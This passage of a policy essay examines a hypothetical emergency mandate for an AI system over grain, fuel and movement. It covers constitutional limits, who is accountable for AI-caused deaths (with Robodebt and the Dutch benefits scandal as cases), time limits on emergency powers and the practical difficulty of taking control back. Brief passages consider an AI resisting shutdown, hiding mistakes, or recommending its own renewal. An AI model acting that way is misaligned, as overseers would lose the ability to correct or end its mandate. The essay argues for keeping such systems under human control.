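An ordinary statute could therefore achieve much of what supporters want. The system could schedule power cuts, direct lorries and calculate rations within minutes, in the name of a minister who could stop it. The statute would have to be most specific about restrictions on movement. German courts require parliament itself to make the essential decisions, above all those that affect basic rights, so a clause allowing "any necessary restriction on travel" would be risky. Locke's objection to transferring legislative power supports much the same rule.

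Parliament would need a constitutional amendment to remove the minister's power to cancel the system's orders, because ministers could no longer answer for orders they couldn't prevent. In most countries an amendment requires a larger majority, and often a second vote or a referendum, so a divided parliament would find it even harder to pass than an ordinary statute.

Even a unanimous amendment might be invalid. Article 79 of Germany's Basic Law forbids any amendment that affects the principles in Article 20, including the principle that state authority comes from the people. A permanent mandate for an AI system would plainly violate that principle, since the people could not influence the system after the first day.

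The 180-day version is a closer case. Supporters could cite a 1970 decision in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court allowed an amendment that replaced court review of some secret wiretaps with review by a body that parliament appointed. The court held, with three judges dissenting, that the unamendable clause permits changes to basic principles if they fit within the constitution's own system. Supporters would argue that a short mandate also modifies the principle without abandoning it. But parliament still chose the wiretap reviewers, while nobody could overrule the AI system for 180 days. A court would probably see that as suspending the principle, and a suspension that covers food and movement is hard to call a modification.

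Supporters might then try to replace the constitution altogether. The Basic Law provides that it will lapse when the German people freely adopt a new constitution. An unamendable clause can't stop a people from replacing the whole constitution, so the law can't settle the matter beyond this point, and the older arguments about consent and self-government apply again. Drafting and adopting a new constitution during a famine would also take far longer than borrowing grain from a neighbour.

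These limits protect people only if a court can apply them in time. Albania's court gave its decision 391 days after the first decree, more than twice the length of the invented mandate. At that pace, the system could issue all its orders before anyone learned whether the bill was valid. France's Constitutional Council can review a law before it takes effect, normally within a month, or within eight days if the government declares the matter urgent. Eight days is a long time in a blackout, but parliament could use the system as an adviser while it waited for the ruling.

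## Who answers for the system's decisions

A court that rules too late to stop an order can still ask who should answer for it. Suppose that on day 60 the AI system in the invented country stops grain deliveries to a mountain district of 40,000 people because the district is using very little fuel. The system has learned from past data that such districts are usually half empty, but this one is using little fuel because the system cut its supply a month earlier. Thirty people die before deliveries resume nine days later. Nobody wrote a rule linking low fuel use to empty houses or noticed when the system began to rely on one.

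### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum. The forum can question and judge the actor, which may then face consequences. An actor can be a person or an organisation, and a forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist.

The definition is deliberately narrow. A website listing every order the system issued would help a forum but could not replace one, because nobody in particular would have to examine it. Consulting the public beforehand doesn't count either, since accountability concerns what the actor has already done. Bovens requires that the actor could face consequences, even if it seldom does, because otherwise it is only volunteering information. The consequences may be informal, such as public disgrace, and a body other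 than the forum may impose them. For example, an ombudsman, who investigates complaints against public bodies, usually can't punish anyone but can report to a parliament that can put pressure on a minister.

An inquiry into the 30 deaths would therefore need someone who has something to lose and can explain why the deliveries stopped. In a ministry run by people, one person often meets both conditions. If an AI system gave the order, an engineer may be able to explain it while the minister who could lose her job cannot.

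### Six candidates

The system itself stopped the deliveries, and it may have had enough data to predict the deaths. It could also answer an inquiry's questions, though not always reliably. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that some AI systems should count as actors in society, alongside people, states and companies, without being treated as persons. But a company can lose money and its managers can lose their careers, while the system could only be retrained or switched off.

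The system's developer controlled the training and testing, and decided what to tell parliament about the results. The company could have known that the system might misread data that the system's own orders had altered, even if it could not have foreseen the failure in this district. A court could fine the company, award damages against it or convict managers who had hidden bad test results. The company would probably blame the ministry's data. It would also have a strong position during the mandate, because bankrupting the only firm that can maintain the software would endanger everyone who depends on it.

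The agency running the system supplied the data and watched the results. Its staff had the best chance of noticing that a district with 40,000 registered residents was getting no grain, and the government could dismiss the agency's director. But if five officials were checking 400 orders a day and could not cancel any, it would be unfair to blame them for the deaths. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who is blamed for the failures of a system they had little control over a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

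The minister decided when to switch the system on, how many people would monitor it and which warnings to take seriously. Under the revocable version of the bill, she could also have cancelled the order. Parliament can remove her for her department's failures even if she made no mistake herself, and Albania's Constitutional Court likewise held that officials remain responsible when they use AI. If nobody could cancel the system's orders, she controlled only the preparations. Parliament could still dismiss her on day 61, but her successor would have no more power over the grain than she had.

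Parliament wrote the mandate, so it could have required a way to cancel the system's orders. It could also foresee that an untested system would make some serious mistake, though not which one. Legislators usually can't be sued or prosecuted for how they vote, so their main risk is losing their seats, perhaps years later in an election about other issues. The minister also answers to Parliament, so members who voted for the bill would be judging a failure that was partly their own.

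The voters who approved the bill had the least control, and relied on what the government told them. No forum can sanction an electorate. The hunger can't count as the electorate's punishment, since most people in the mountain district may have voted no. Hobbes would treat all the citizens as having authorized the order, including those who starved, which is a good reason to look for someone else to answer for it. Taxpayers would pay any compensation, but sharing the cost doesn't explain the deaths or make anyone more careful next time.

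### The responsibility gap

None of the six may have had enough control to deserve blame. Andreas Matthias described this problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person can predict and control what it does. If the machine changes its own rules as it learns, the maker or operator may lose that ability, and Matthias thought it would then be unjust to blame them. Society would have to either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible.

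Robert Sparrow takes a stricter view in *Killer Robots* (2007), arguing that armies should not use autonomous weapons because fighting a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers could not predict its choice and may have warned of the risk. The commander sent the aircraft but didn't pick the target, and punishing the machine would make no sense unless it could suffer.

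One reply is that people who authorise a risky system can answer for taking the risk. A man who lets an unfamiliar dog loose in a playground is at fault if it bites a child, even though he couldn't predict which one. By the same reasoning, Parliament was at fault for giving an untested system power over food with no way to cancel an order, whether or not it foresaw the deaths in the mountains.

Holding parliament responsible for deaths the system causes works well if parliament was reckless in authorising it. But a careful parliament may have tested the system for months and had famine as the only alternative. The deaths might then be nobody's fault, as when a patient dies despite competent surgery. Human governments cause blameless deaths too. The larger weakness is that parliament would answer only for the decision to switch the system on, while the system, at 400 orders a day, would issue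 72,000 during its mandate.

In another reply, *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens propose that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous machine does. The invented country's prime minister might promise in writing to resign if the system's orders caused avoidable deaths, which would give her a reason to ask difficult questions before day 1.

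Agreeing to take the blame doesn't make a person guilty. A man who volunteers to serve his brother's prison sentence is still innocent. But this objection applies much less to removing someone from office or making them pay compensation. Ministers lose office for other people's mistakes, and many countries make nuclear plant operators pay for accidents whether or not they were careless.

Someone can therefore be accountable for the system's decisions even if no one is to blame for them, because Bovens's definition requires an explanation but not guilt. A prime minister with no access to the system's records and no right to question its developer could resign over the deaths but could not explain why they happened.

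### Whether switching the system off is a punishment

Bovens's definition of accountability counts a forum's power to block or change decisions as a possible consequence, so it might cover retraining an AI system or switching it off. But neither would do much of what people expect from punishment. Retraining may stop the system from repeating a mistake, though it doesn't compensate bereaved families. It can express condemnation only to the people watching, unless the system can understand that it did wrong.

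Parliament should direct its sanctions at people, not at the system. It should want the system to be corrigible, meaning disposed to accept correction and shutdown by those entitled to order them. A fully corrigible system has no reason to avoid being switched off, so the threat of shutdown would not change its behaviour. Supporters of the bill might say that the threat would deter a system that has goals, much as the threat of dismissal deters an official. But a system that wanted to avoid shutdown would have a reason to conceal mistakes and resist, as well as a reason to behave well, so parliament would be safer with one that sanctions could not deter. Switching off the system can still penalise its developer if the developer loses the contract.

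### Robodebt

Two failures of automated government show how long it can take to find out who was responsible. Both happened in working democracies and involved much simpler systems than the one in the bill.

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for benefit overpayments. It averaged a person's income from tax records evenly over the period and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second, when she claimed benefits. Averaging would show her earning A$500 every fortnight, so she would seem to have hidden income. If people couldn't explain the difference, the government demanded repayment.

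According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse, told an Australian news agency that the scheme took A$11,500 from her bank account without warning, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*. It left her unable to pay for her daughter's medical care. The court also refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts.

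In late 2014, before Robodebt began, government lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law, but the proposal that went to cabinet falsely said that the way officials assessed income would not change. A tribunal later rejected debts based on averaging in numerous cases, but the government continued the scheme. Victoria Legal Aid's *Learning from the failures of Robodebt* records that the Commonwealth Ombudsman recommended improvements in April 2017 and that a Senate committee recommended a pause in June. Deanna Amato's case, which Victoria Legal Aid took to the Federal Court, established that Robodebt was unlawful. The scheme ended in November 2019, a week after the case went to court.

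The government returned the money it had collected and paid about A$112 million in a first settlement. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, then uncovered thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. These led to a second settlement, which the court approved in June 2026, of up to A$548.5 million, including legal and administrative costs. Services Australia expects payments for individually assessed claims to start in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began (*New robodebt class action settlement*).

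Few of those responsible for Robodebt faced serious consequences. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison, who had taken the proposal to cabinet as a minister. The anti-corruption body at first refused to investigate. Its independent inspector found that the commissioner had failed to remove himself fully from that decision, and the body agreed to reconsider, according to The Conversation's *In failing to probe Robodebt, Australia’s anti-corruption body fell*.

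The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, published in March 2026, reports that two former officials engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled another department while the cabinet proposal was being prepared, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison. It referred nobody for prosecution, because the admissible evidence was too weak and key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial.

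Robodebt produced something like a responsibility gap even though it did not use machine learning. Any official could have explained its arithmetic, but responsibility was spread across two departments, several ministers and a cabinet that had received false information.

An AI system could make such a case harder to win. The claimants in the second settlement alleged misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that a public officer knew an act was unlawful or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The claim never went to trial, but the judge thought it would have been easy to hold the government liable for its officers' wrongdoing. If an AI system had devised the averaging itself, the claimants would still have had to find a human officer with that knowledge or indifference.

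### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, mostly in the decade before 2019. It often demanded a whole year's childcare benefit back because of a small error, such as a missing signature, and some families owed tens of thousands of euros. Software scored applications for risk and selected some for checking. For a time, it took into account whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials then made the repayment demands, so automation played a smaller part than in Robodebt.

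The National Ombudsman criticised the tax authority in 2017 over its treatment of about 200 families. A lawyer for the parents, two members of parliament and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws gradually uncovered the rest. In *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), a parliamentary committee blamed ministers, officials, parliament itself for passing the harsh law, and the courts. Parents could go to court throughout those years, but until October 2019 the highest administrative court upheld the tax authority's practice of reclaiming everything.

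Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, two months before an election that was already due. Rutte won it and led the next government. Prosecutors had declined to bring charges, partly because the tax authority, as part of the state, had immunity.

Compensation has taken years. About 69,500 parents applied by the deadline at the end of 2023, according to a progress report in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications. By the end of 2025 the government had paid more than €1.7 billion, according to its answers to the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house of parliament. Parents recognised as victims had received an average of about €40,400, which implies roughly 42,000 victims, and about 60% had received the minimum of €30,000. Officials had by then assessed nearly all the applications, but some parents were still waiting for compensation for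 further losses. In July 2026 the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) described the operation as moving towards completion but still developing. It also responded to concerns that the state might have overpaid some people.

### What the bill would have to keep

In both countries, courts, ombudsmen, legislators and journalists exposed the failure and obtained redress, and the agencies could not close them down. A mandate that suspended these bodies would remove the means of holding anyone accountable. Later inquiries depend on records and complaints that people make at the time, so suspending these bodies for 180 days and holding an inquiry afterwards, as supporters of the bill could propose, would weaken that inquiry. It would also come too late for the mountain district, which needed grain within days.

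Supporters could also object that the existing bodies were painfully slow and sometimes wrong. That is true, and it means that preserving them would not be enough. They would need faster procedures and their own sources of information, because checks that rely on the same information can fail together, as Rost warns. Wilson's deception of the Ombudsman is an example. Several of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations deal with these weaknesses, and would fit the bill with small changes. To keep the system's decisions open to challenge, the bill would have to provide for:

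- courts that can suspend an order within hours, and publicly funded lawyers to bring the cases
- published rulings, with a duty to correct the same mistake for everyone it affects
- a parliament that keeps sitting and can summon the minister, the agency's director and the developer
- an ombudsman and a technical auditor who can take the data they need, and officials with a legal duty to help them
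- records of orders, warnings and human decisions, stored where neither the system nor its developer can alter them
- a named official for each domain who accepts liability in advance and remains answerable after leaving office
- compensation from the state that doesn't depend on proving what any official knew

The duty to correct a mistake for everyone addresses a central failure of Robodebt. People won their cases at the tribunal, but the government went on averaging other people's incomes. Abiri argues that a remedy should fix the rule as well as the individual result. In the mountain district, a judge who restored one village's grain would also have to stop the system from treating low fuel use anywhere else as a sign of empty houses.

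A system that controls electricity, fuel and movement could stop courts, deputies, inspectors and the press from working even if no one suspended them. Judges can't hold a hearing without electricity, and a reporter may need fuel and a travel permit to reach the mountains. The bill would therefore have to reserve electricity, fuel and free passage for all of them, and put those reserves under human control.

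## Time limits and the record of emergency powers

Even if courts, deputies and reporters can keep working throughout the AI system's mandate, somebody still has to make sure it ends on day 180. The bill has a sunset clause but also allows renewal. Hitler's Enabling Act had an end date too, and the regime renewed it three times. Other attempts to keep extraordinary power temporary have gone better, and the one that succeeded for longest was in Rome.

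### The Roman dictatorship

For about three centuries from around 500 BC, the Roman Republic dealt with many of its worst emergencies by putting one man in charge. On the Senate's advice, one of the two consuls, the elected heads of government, would name a dictator, normally someone other than himself. The dictator received a particular task, such as fighting a war or holding an election, and had to step down when he finished it or after six months, whichever came first. The consuls stayed in office under him. He had to preserve the constitution and could not replace it. According to the historian Livy, Cincinnatus left his farm in 458 BC to rescue a trapped army and gave up the dictatorship on the sixteenth day.

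Dictators had good reasons to respect the limit. They commanded citizen soldiers who wanted to go home, and they would soon be private citizens again, living among rivals who could prosecute them.

By the first century BC, soldiers depended on their generals for land and pay. Sulla won a civil war and in 82 BC had himself made dictator by a new law, which set no time limit and gave him the task of writing laws and settling the state. He had many opponents killed, rebuilt the constitution to strengthen the Senate, and resigned within about three years. Julius Caesar started a civil war partly because his enemies planned to prosecute him once he gave up his command. He was dictator for eleven days in 49 BC, then was appointed for ten years in 46 and for life in early 44, shortly before a group of senators murdered him.

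Machiavelli argued in his *Discourses on Livy* that short, lawful dictatorships had helped Rome and that long terms in power had enslaved it. The history fits his argument, but a legal time limit gives little protection against someone like Sulla, who had an army behind him when he dropped the limit.

### Defending a constitution or replacing it

Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, built a theory on this contrast in *Dictatorship* (1921). A "commissary" dictator holds a commission from an existing authority and suspends parts of the constitution to save it. A "sovereign" dictator wants to abolish the existing constitution and claims to act for a people that is about to make a new one. One of Schmitt's examples was France's National Convention, which adopted a constitution in 1793, postponed it until peace came, and governed by emergency measures.

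It can be hard to tell at the time which kind of dictator a country has. Either kind might close a newspaper, and Sulla had a legal commission to make a new constitution. Antal (2025) describes a related dilemma, in which emergency powers let a government depart from the legal order they are supposed to protect.

An AI system could cross Schmitt's line without anyone intending it to. Suppose the invented country's system finds that district councils waste heating fuel, and it permanently merges half of them. This may be a sensible way to save fuel, but the next parliament would inherit a different system of local government. The bill could prevent this by making every order lapse when the mandate ends.

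The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter believed that democracies sometimes need this kind of government to survive. In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), he examined ancient Rome and the modern emergencies of Germany, France, Britain and the United States, and set eleven conditions. The main ones are:

- The dictatorship must be necessary to preserve the state and its constitution.
- Those who will hold the power must not decide when it begins or when it ends.
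- There must be specific arrangements for ending it before it starts.
- Its holders must act within the law and disturb rights and procedures no more than the crisis requires.
- None of its measures may be permanent.
- Somebody must remain responsible for every action.
- It must end with the crisis, and the country must return as fully as possible to its earlier system.

Rossiter also wanted the people who exercised emergency powers to represent every group with an interest in defending the constitution. Britain's wartime coalition came close, since it included all three main parties. An AI system doesn't represent anyone in this sense, so the invented country would need a cross-party cabinet above it, with the power to cancel its orders.

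Most of the conditions are sensible, but they depend on someone judging that the crisis is over, and a majority that likes the new arrangements can always judge that it isn't over.

### Raising the majority at each renewal

Bruce Ackerman, an American constitutional lawyer, proposed time limits on emergency powers in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written with terrorist attacks in mind. The executive could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then keep the emergency going for two or three months. After that, it would take 60% of the votes to continue for two months, 70% for two more, and 80% for every two months beyond that. The emergency would end by default, without anyone having to prove it was over, unless enough legislators from outside the governing party voted to extend it.

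Suppose the invented parliament has 200 members, and the bill gives the system 60 days at a time instead of 180. If absent members count as voting no, the thresholds work out like this:

| Vote on | Yes votes needed | Members who can stop the mandate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Day 0 | 101 | 100 |
| Day 60 | 120 | 81 |
| Day 120 | 140 | 61 |
| Day 180, and every 60 days after | 160 | 41 |

A minority could end the mandate as early as the vote on day 60. If 130 members supported the system throughout, it would survive that vote but lose its powers on day 120. Under the original bill, the same 130 members could keep it in power for 180 days and then renew its mandate for as long as they liked, assuming renewal takes only a simple majority.

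The drawback is that a small group can end a mandate the country needs. On day 180, for example, 41 members from the grain-growing districts could demand a double ration for their voters in return for their support. Ackerman would answer that a danger serious enough to justify such powers should be plain to four-fifths of a legislature. That is plausible after an invasion, but less so in a long food shortage that hurts some regions much more than others. Requiring a two-thirds majority for early withdrawal would at least confine this bargaining to the renewal votes.

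The thresholds also have to be in the constitution. If they were only in the bill, 101 members could repeal them on day 59. Bjørnskov and Voigt's *State of Emergency* (2024) similarly studies constitutions rather than ordinary statutes because governments can change statutes quickly once an emergency arises.

South Africa's constitution has a milder version of Ackerman's rule. A simple majority of the National Assembly can extend a state of emergency once, for up to three months, and every later extension needs 60% of the members. During the COVID-19 pandemic, however, the government declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute, which let a minister extend it month by month. It lasted just over two years without any such vote. A constitution with a rising threshold therefore also needs a rule that stops the government from getting the same powers in some other way.

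### How often the powers end

*Returning to the Status Quo Ante?*, a chapter of a book by Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), examines how quickly countries recovered their earlier civil liberties and quality of institutions after 850 emergencies around the world. A fair share recovered very rapidly, but others took a long time, and some may never have recovered in practice. Recovery was slower where the constitution gave the executive more power during an emergency, although these countries may differ in other ways that also slow recovery.

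In the United States, renewing emergencies has become routine. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, counts more than 40 continuing national emergencies. Most of them support sanctions on foreign countries or people, and American life goes on as usual, so the number overstates the problem. But the rule for ending them is almost the reverse of Ackerman's. An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, which requires only a notice. Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to end one over the president's veto. In 2019 Congress voted to end Donald Trump's emergency on the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House fell short of the votes to override him.

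Emergency powers can also outlive the emergency. France declared a state of emergency for 12 days after the Paris attacks of November 2015, then kept renewing it until 2017. Just before it expired, according to Johnson's *Permanent Emergency* (2026), parliament made several of its powers permanent, including powers to close places of worship and to restrict people's movements without a warrant. Israel has instead kept renewing its state of emergency since 1948. Johnson blames constitutions that carefully set out how an emergency begins but contain far too little about how it must end.

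The economist Robert Higgs suggested a more general explanation, the "ratchet effect". As Good Authority's *Will governments use pandemic emergency orders to expand their powers indefinitely* summarises it, governments grow in a crisis and never shrink all the way back, because officials get used to the new powers.

The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben goes much further in *State of Exception* (2003), arguing that governments, including democratic ones, increasingly use emergency powers as a normal way of governing, so that the line between emergency and ordinary law disappears. France fits this description quite well. In February 2020 Agamben applied the idea to Italy's first measures against COVID-19 and called them unfounded. He was badly wrong about the epidemic. Italy's government did repeatedly extend its six-month state of emergency, but let it lapse in March 2022.

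Other powers have lapsed too. Indira Gandhi suspended many civil liberties in India in 1975. She called an election in 1977 and lost, and the next parliament made emergencies harder to declare. DIPD's *Regeringer bør rulle nødlovgivning tilbage* reports that Norway's parliament passed an emergency act valid for one month during the pandemic. Canada's emergency legislation was to run until the end of September. The British act came up for review every six months, and most of its temporary powers expired after two years. In 2023 the US Congress passed a resolution ending the national emergency over COVID-19, and President Biden signed it.

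Agamben could reply that these powers ended only formally, as in France. That is a fair reason to be careful about what counts as an ending, but it doesn't explain why some countries in Bjørnskov and Voigt's study recovered their civil liberties quickly. Emergency powers often end, but not reliably enough for the invented parliament to depend on the date in its bill.

### Whether emergencies damage democracy

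Even an emergency that ends may leave a country less democratic than before. In *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), Lührmann and Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found them 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This is a relative increase, so if a democracy had a 4% chance of eroding in an ordinary year, it would have a 7% chance in a year of emergency and would still most likely not erode. An earlier edition of the same paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the increase at 59% for the same countries and years. The risk was higher under emergencies in both editions, but the size of the increase evidently depends on how the researchers do the analysis.

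It is hard to separate the harm that emergencies do to a democracy from the problems that lead to them. The earlier edition compares emergencies to a fever, which may be a symptom of a sick democracy as well as something that makes it worse. After a failed coup in July 2016, Turkey declared a three-month emergency that lasted two years. *State of Emergency* describes how President Erdoğan used it to detain thousands of people without trial, dismiss more than 100,000 public employees and change the constitution in his own favour. The emergency plainly helped him, but the coup attempt shows that Turkey was already in trouble, and he might have found other ways to do much of this.

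It is also hard to separate the effects of emergency powers from those of terrorism. *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2020) studied 79 countries with Western-style constitutions and found that governments generally became much more repressive after declaring an emergency, and that countries already under one were more likely to suffer further attacks. This may be because repression provokes terrorists, or because governments that expect more attacks are quicker to declare emergencies. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* considers three routes from terrorism to democratic decline, and tentatively puts more weight on the growth of the state's security apparatus and on populist politics than on emergency powers themselves. If that is right, simply comparing countries with and without emergencies would overstate how much emergency powers contribute to democratic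 decline.

Natural disasters are a better test because governments don't cause them. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *Emergencies*, used data on up to 122 countries from 1990 to 2011. They scored each constitution on the extra powers it gave the executive in an emergency, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property and censoring the media. After allowing for the number of people a disaster affected, they found more deaths in countries with stronger powers, although they had expected that such powers might save lives. Their preferred explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power.

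That explanation may be right, but the study can't establish it. Bad government may lead to both sweeping emergency powers and badly built houses, even though it doesn't cause earthquakes. The number of people affected is also only a rough measure of how deadly a disaster was bound to be. Still, the result is awkward for supporters of the bill, who assume that concentrating power over food and fuel will save lives.

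### The pandemic as a test

COVID-19 reached nearly every country within a few months, so governments' responses were unusually easy to compare. By 10 May 2020, 99 governments had declared a state of emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *This time is different?*, followed 158 countries day by day to see what predicted a declaration. On a 0-to-1 scale of the extra powers a declaration would give the government, a score 0.1 higher was associated with more than double the odds of declaring on a given day. Hospital capacity made no detectable difference.

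Bjørnskov and Voigt conclude that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant, but their results contradict this, because governments were also significantly more likely to declare an emergency as infections rose. They also warn that governments misused the pandemic to act against journalists, yet in their data, governments that had declared an emergency were no more likely to do so than those that hadn't. The study is good evidence that governments respond to the powers available to them, but much weaker evidence about how they use those powers.

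It also found that governments with strong powers to rule by decree were less likely to declare an emergency. Argentina's president issued about 50 emergency decrees without declaring one. Strict rules for formal emergencies may therefore achieve little in such countries, as they did in South Africa. Bjørnskov and Voigt still want constitutions to limit how long an emergency can last, to end all emergency legislation when the emergency ends, and to let courts review it afterwards.

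Governments sometimes break the rules on emergency powers. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, classified 115 of 853 declarations, about 13%, as unlawful. Exceeding the constitution's maximum term was one of the criteria. Unlawful declarations were more likely in autocracies and in countries where a second chamber had to approve the declaration. Perhaps some governments respond to an extra approval requirement by bypassing it, which is also a risk for Ackerman's scheme.

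During the pandemic, the pattern across regime types reversed. In *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies and that a stronger rule of law was associated with a higher risk. One possible reason is that democratic constitutions set more limits that a government can break. The invented country therefore can't assume that a good democratic record will make its government keep to the mandate's terms.

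Emergency powers granted during the pandemic had different outcomes in Hungary and the United Kingdom. On 30 March 2020, Hungary's parliament let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree indefinitely, according to *Pandemic Backsliding*, a policy brief from V-Dem, a Swedish-based institute that measures democracy. The law was no longer in force by the end of June. But in Kettemann and Lachmayer's *Pandemocracy in Europe* (2022), a collection of studies, Zoltán Szente and Fruzsina Gárdos-Orosz argue that the government had meanwhile prepared the legal system for a long-term state of exception, with wide executive powers even in normal times. In the same book, Robert Thomas writes that the British Parliament also fast-tracked legislation giving ministers extensive powers, but later resumed its scrutiny of the government.

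### When the holder is an AI system

All this evidence is about human rulers, and some of their reasons for clinging to office wouldn't apply to an AI system. It has no career or fortune to protect, and unlike Caesar, it needn't fear prosecution when it steps down. But personal ambition is only part of the reason emergency powers last, so an AI system wouldn't necessarily be easier to dismiss than a general. In France, an elected parliament made the powers permanent, and a parliament could do the same with an AI system's powers over food and fuel.

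The system would also lack some of the reasons human rulers have to give up power. Romans admired Cincinnatus for returning to his farm, and a dictator who refused to step down would have lost the respect of the people he had to live among. An AI system has no such reputation to lose. It also doesn't age. Hosni Mubarak governed Egypt under a state of emergency for his whole presidency, from 1981 to 2011, but every human ruler eventually dies. An AI system's operators could keep replacing its hardware and updating its software for as long as somebody paid them.

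Those operators may have their own reasons to want a longer mandate. The developer may earn more from it, the agency's staff may lose their jobs when it ends, and ministers may be glad not to have to cut rations themselves. They could prolong the mandate without seizing power, by advising parliament at each renewal that another 60 days would be prudent. Rossiter's rule that those who hold the power must not decide when it ends should therefore cover the operators as well as the system. Parliament could also agree a fixed fee with the developer, so that the company earned the same whether the mandate lasted 60 days or 180.

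Even an honest system might recommend its own renewal every time. If parliament has told it to minimise deaths, it will compare the deaths it expects on day 181 under its own management with those it expects under ministers. If it manages grain better than they do, it will advise parliament to keep it, and the same reasoning will apply on day 241 and day 1,001. Parliament should therefore vote on whether the emergency has ended. Under Rossiter's conditions, the mandate ends with the crisis, even if the system would still do better than the ministers who replace it.

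Rozenshtein warns that a president's own AI systems may soon assess threats and determine what counts as an emergency. That would undermine Ackerman's scheme, which relies on opposition members forming their own view. If all 200 members of a legislature base their votes on the same forecast, an alarming forecast could lead 160 of them to vote in favor almost as easily as 101, whether or not it was accurate.

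Besides keeping its own engineers and meters, parliament could fix the test for renewal before the mandate begins. For example, the mandate might end once the grid had met demand for 30 days in a row and inspectors had counted two months of grain in the warehouses. This test would be harder to manipulate than a forecast, but a grid that has run smoothly for 30 days under the AI system may not do so under people. Parliament could find out by putting people back in charge of one district for a week before each vote, if enough of them still knew how to run it.

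## Whether control can be taken back in practice

Suppose the invented parliament lets the mandate lapse, and at midnight on day 180 the AI system loses every legal power over electricity, fuel, food and movement. Ministers again have the right to govern, but they may not be able to. The grid and the food supply may no longer work without the system, and the people who used to run them may have left or forgotten how. The public may still get its information from the system, which may also go on giving orders.

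### Services that only the system can run

The system may have run the grid in a way that people can't copy. Suppose the country can generate 1,000 megawatts. Human operators keep 150 in reserve so that they have time to react when something fails, which leaves 850 for customers. The system reacts much faster, so it keeps only 50 in reserve and supplies 950. Over six months, clinics plug in refrigerators and bakeries reopen because of the extra 100 megawatts. If human operators took over again on day 181, they would need the larger reserve, and ministers would have to cut off some of these customers even if every operator were present and fully trained.

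Supporters of the bill wanted this kind of improvement, but it makes the mandate harder to end. Ministers can count the clinics that would lose electricity if the mandate ended, while the harm of keeping the system for another 60 days is uncertain. They might reasonably wait until they have built another power station, but more clinics would connect in the meantime.

Small technical choices can also make a society more dependent on the system. Engineers may remove manual switches that nobody uses, and the only current list of each household's rations may be stored on the developer's servers. A ministry could rebuild that list in about a month, but households would still need food during that time.

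### Staff and skills

Suppose the national control room starts with 60 operators and needs 40 to cover every shift. If 5% of those remaining leave each month, and nobody replaces them because the system does the work, about 44 are left after six months and 32 after twelve. There would be enough operators to take over at the end of a first 180-day mandate, but too few after a renewal of the same length.

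The operators who stay may also get worse at the job. Most of the direct evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI tool for spotting growths. Doctors then used the tool on some days and not on others. The study compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after.

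The share of these examinations that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The drop (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the tool and were less attentive without it.

The study can't confirm that explanation, because it was observational and didn't record how long the doctors spent looking. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Examinations that did use AI in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier rate. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial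 Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the two groups of patients probably still differed in ways the adjustment missed.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in this study alone. Later results are more reassuring. In Norway, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found a growth of at least five millimetres:

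| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
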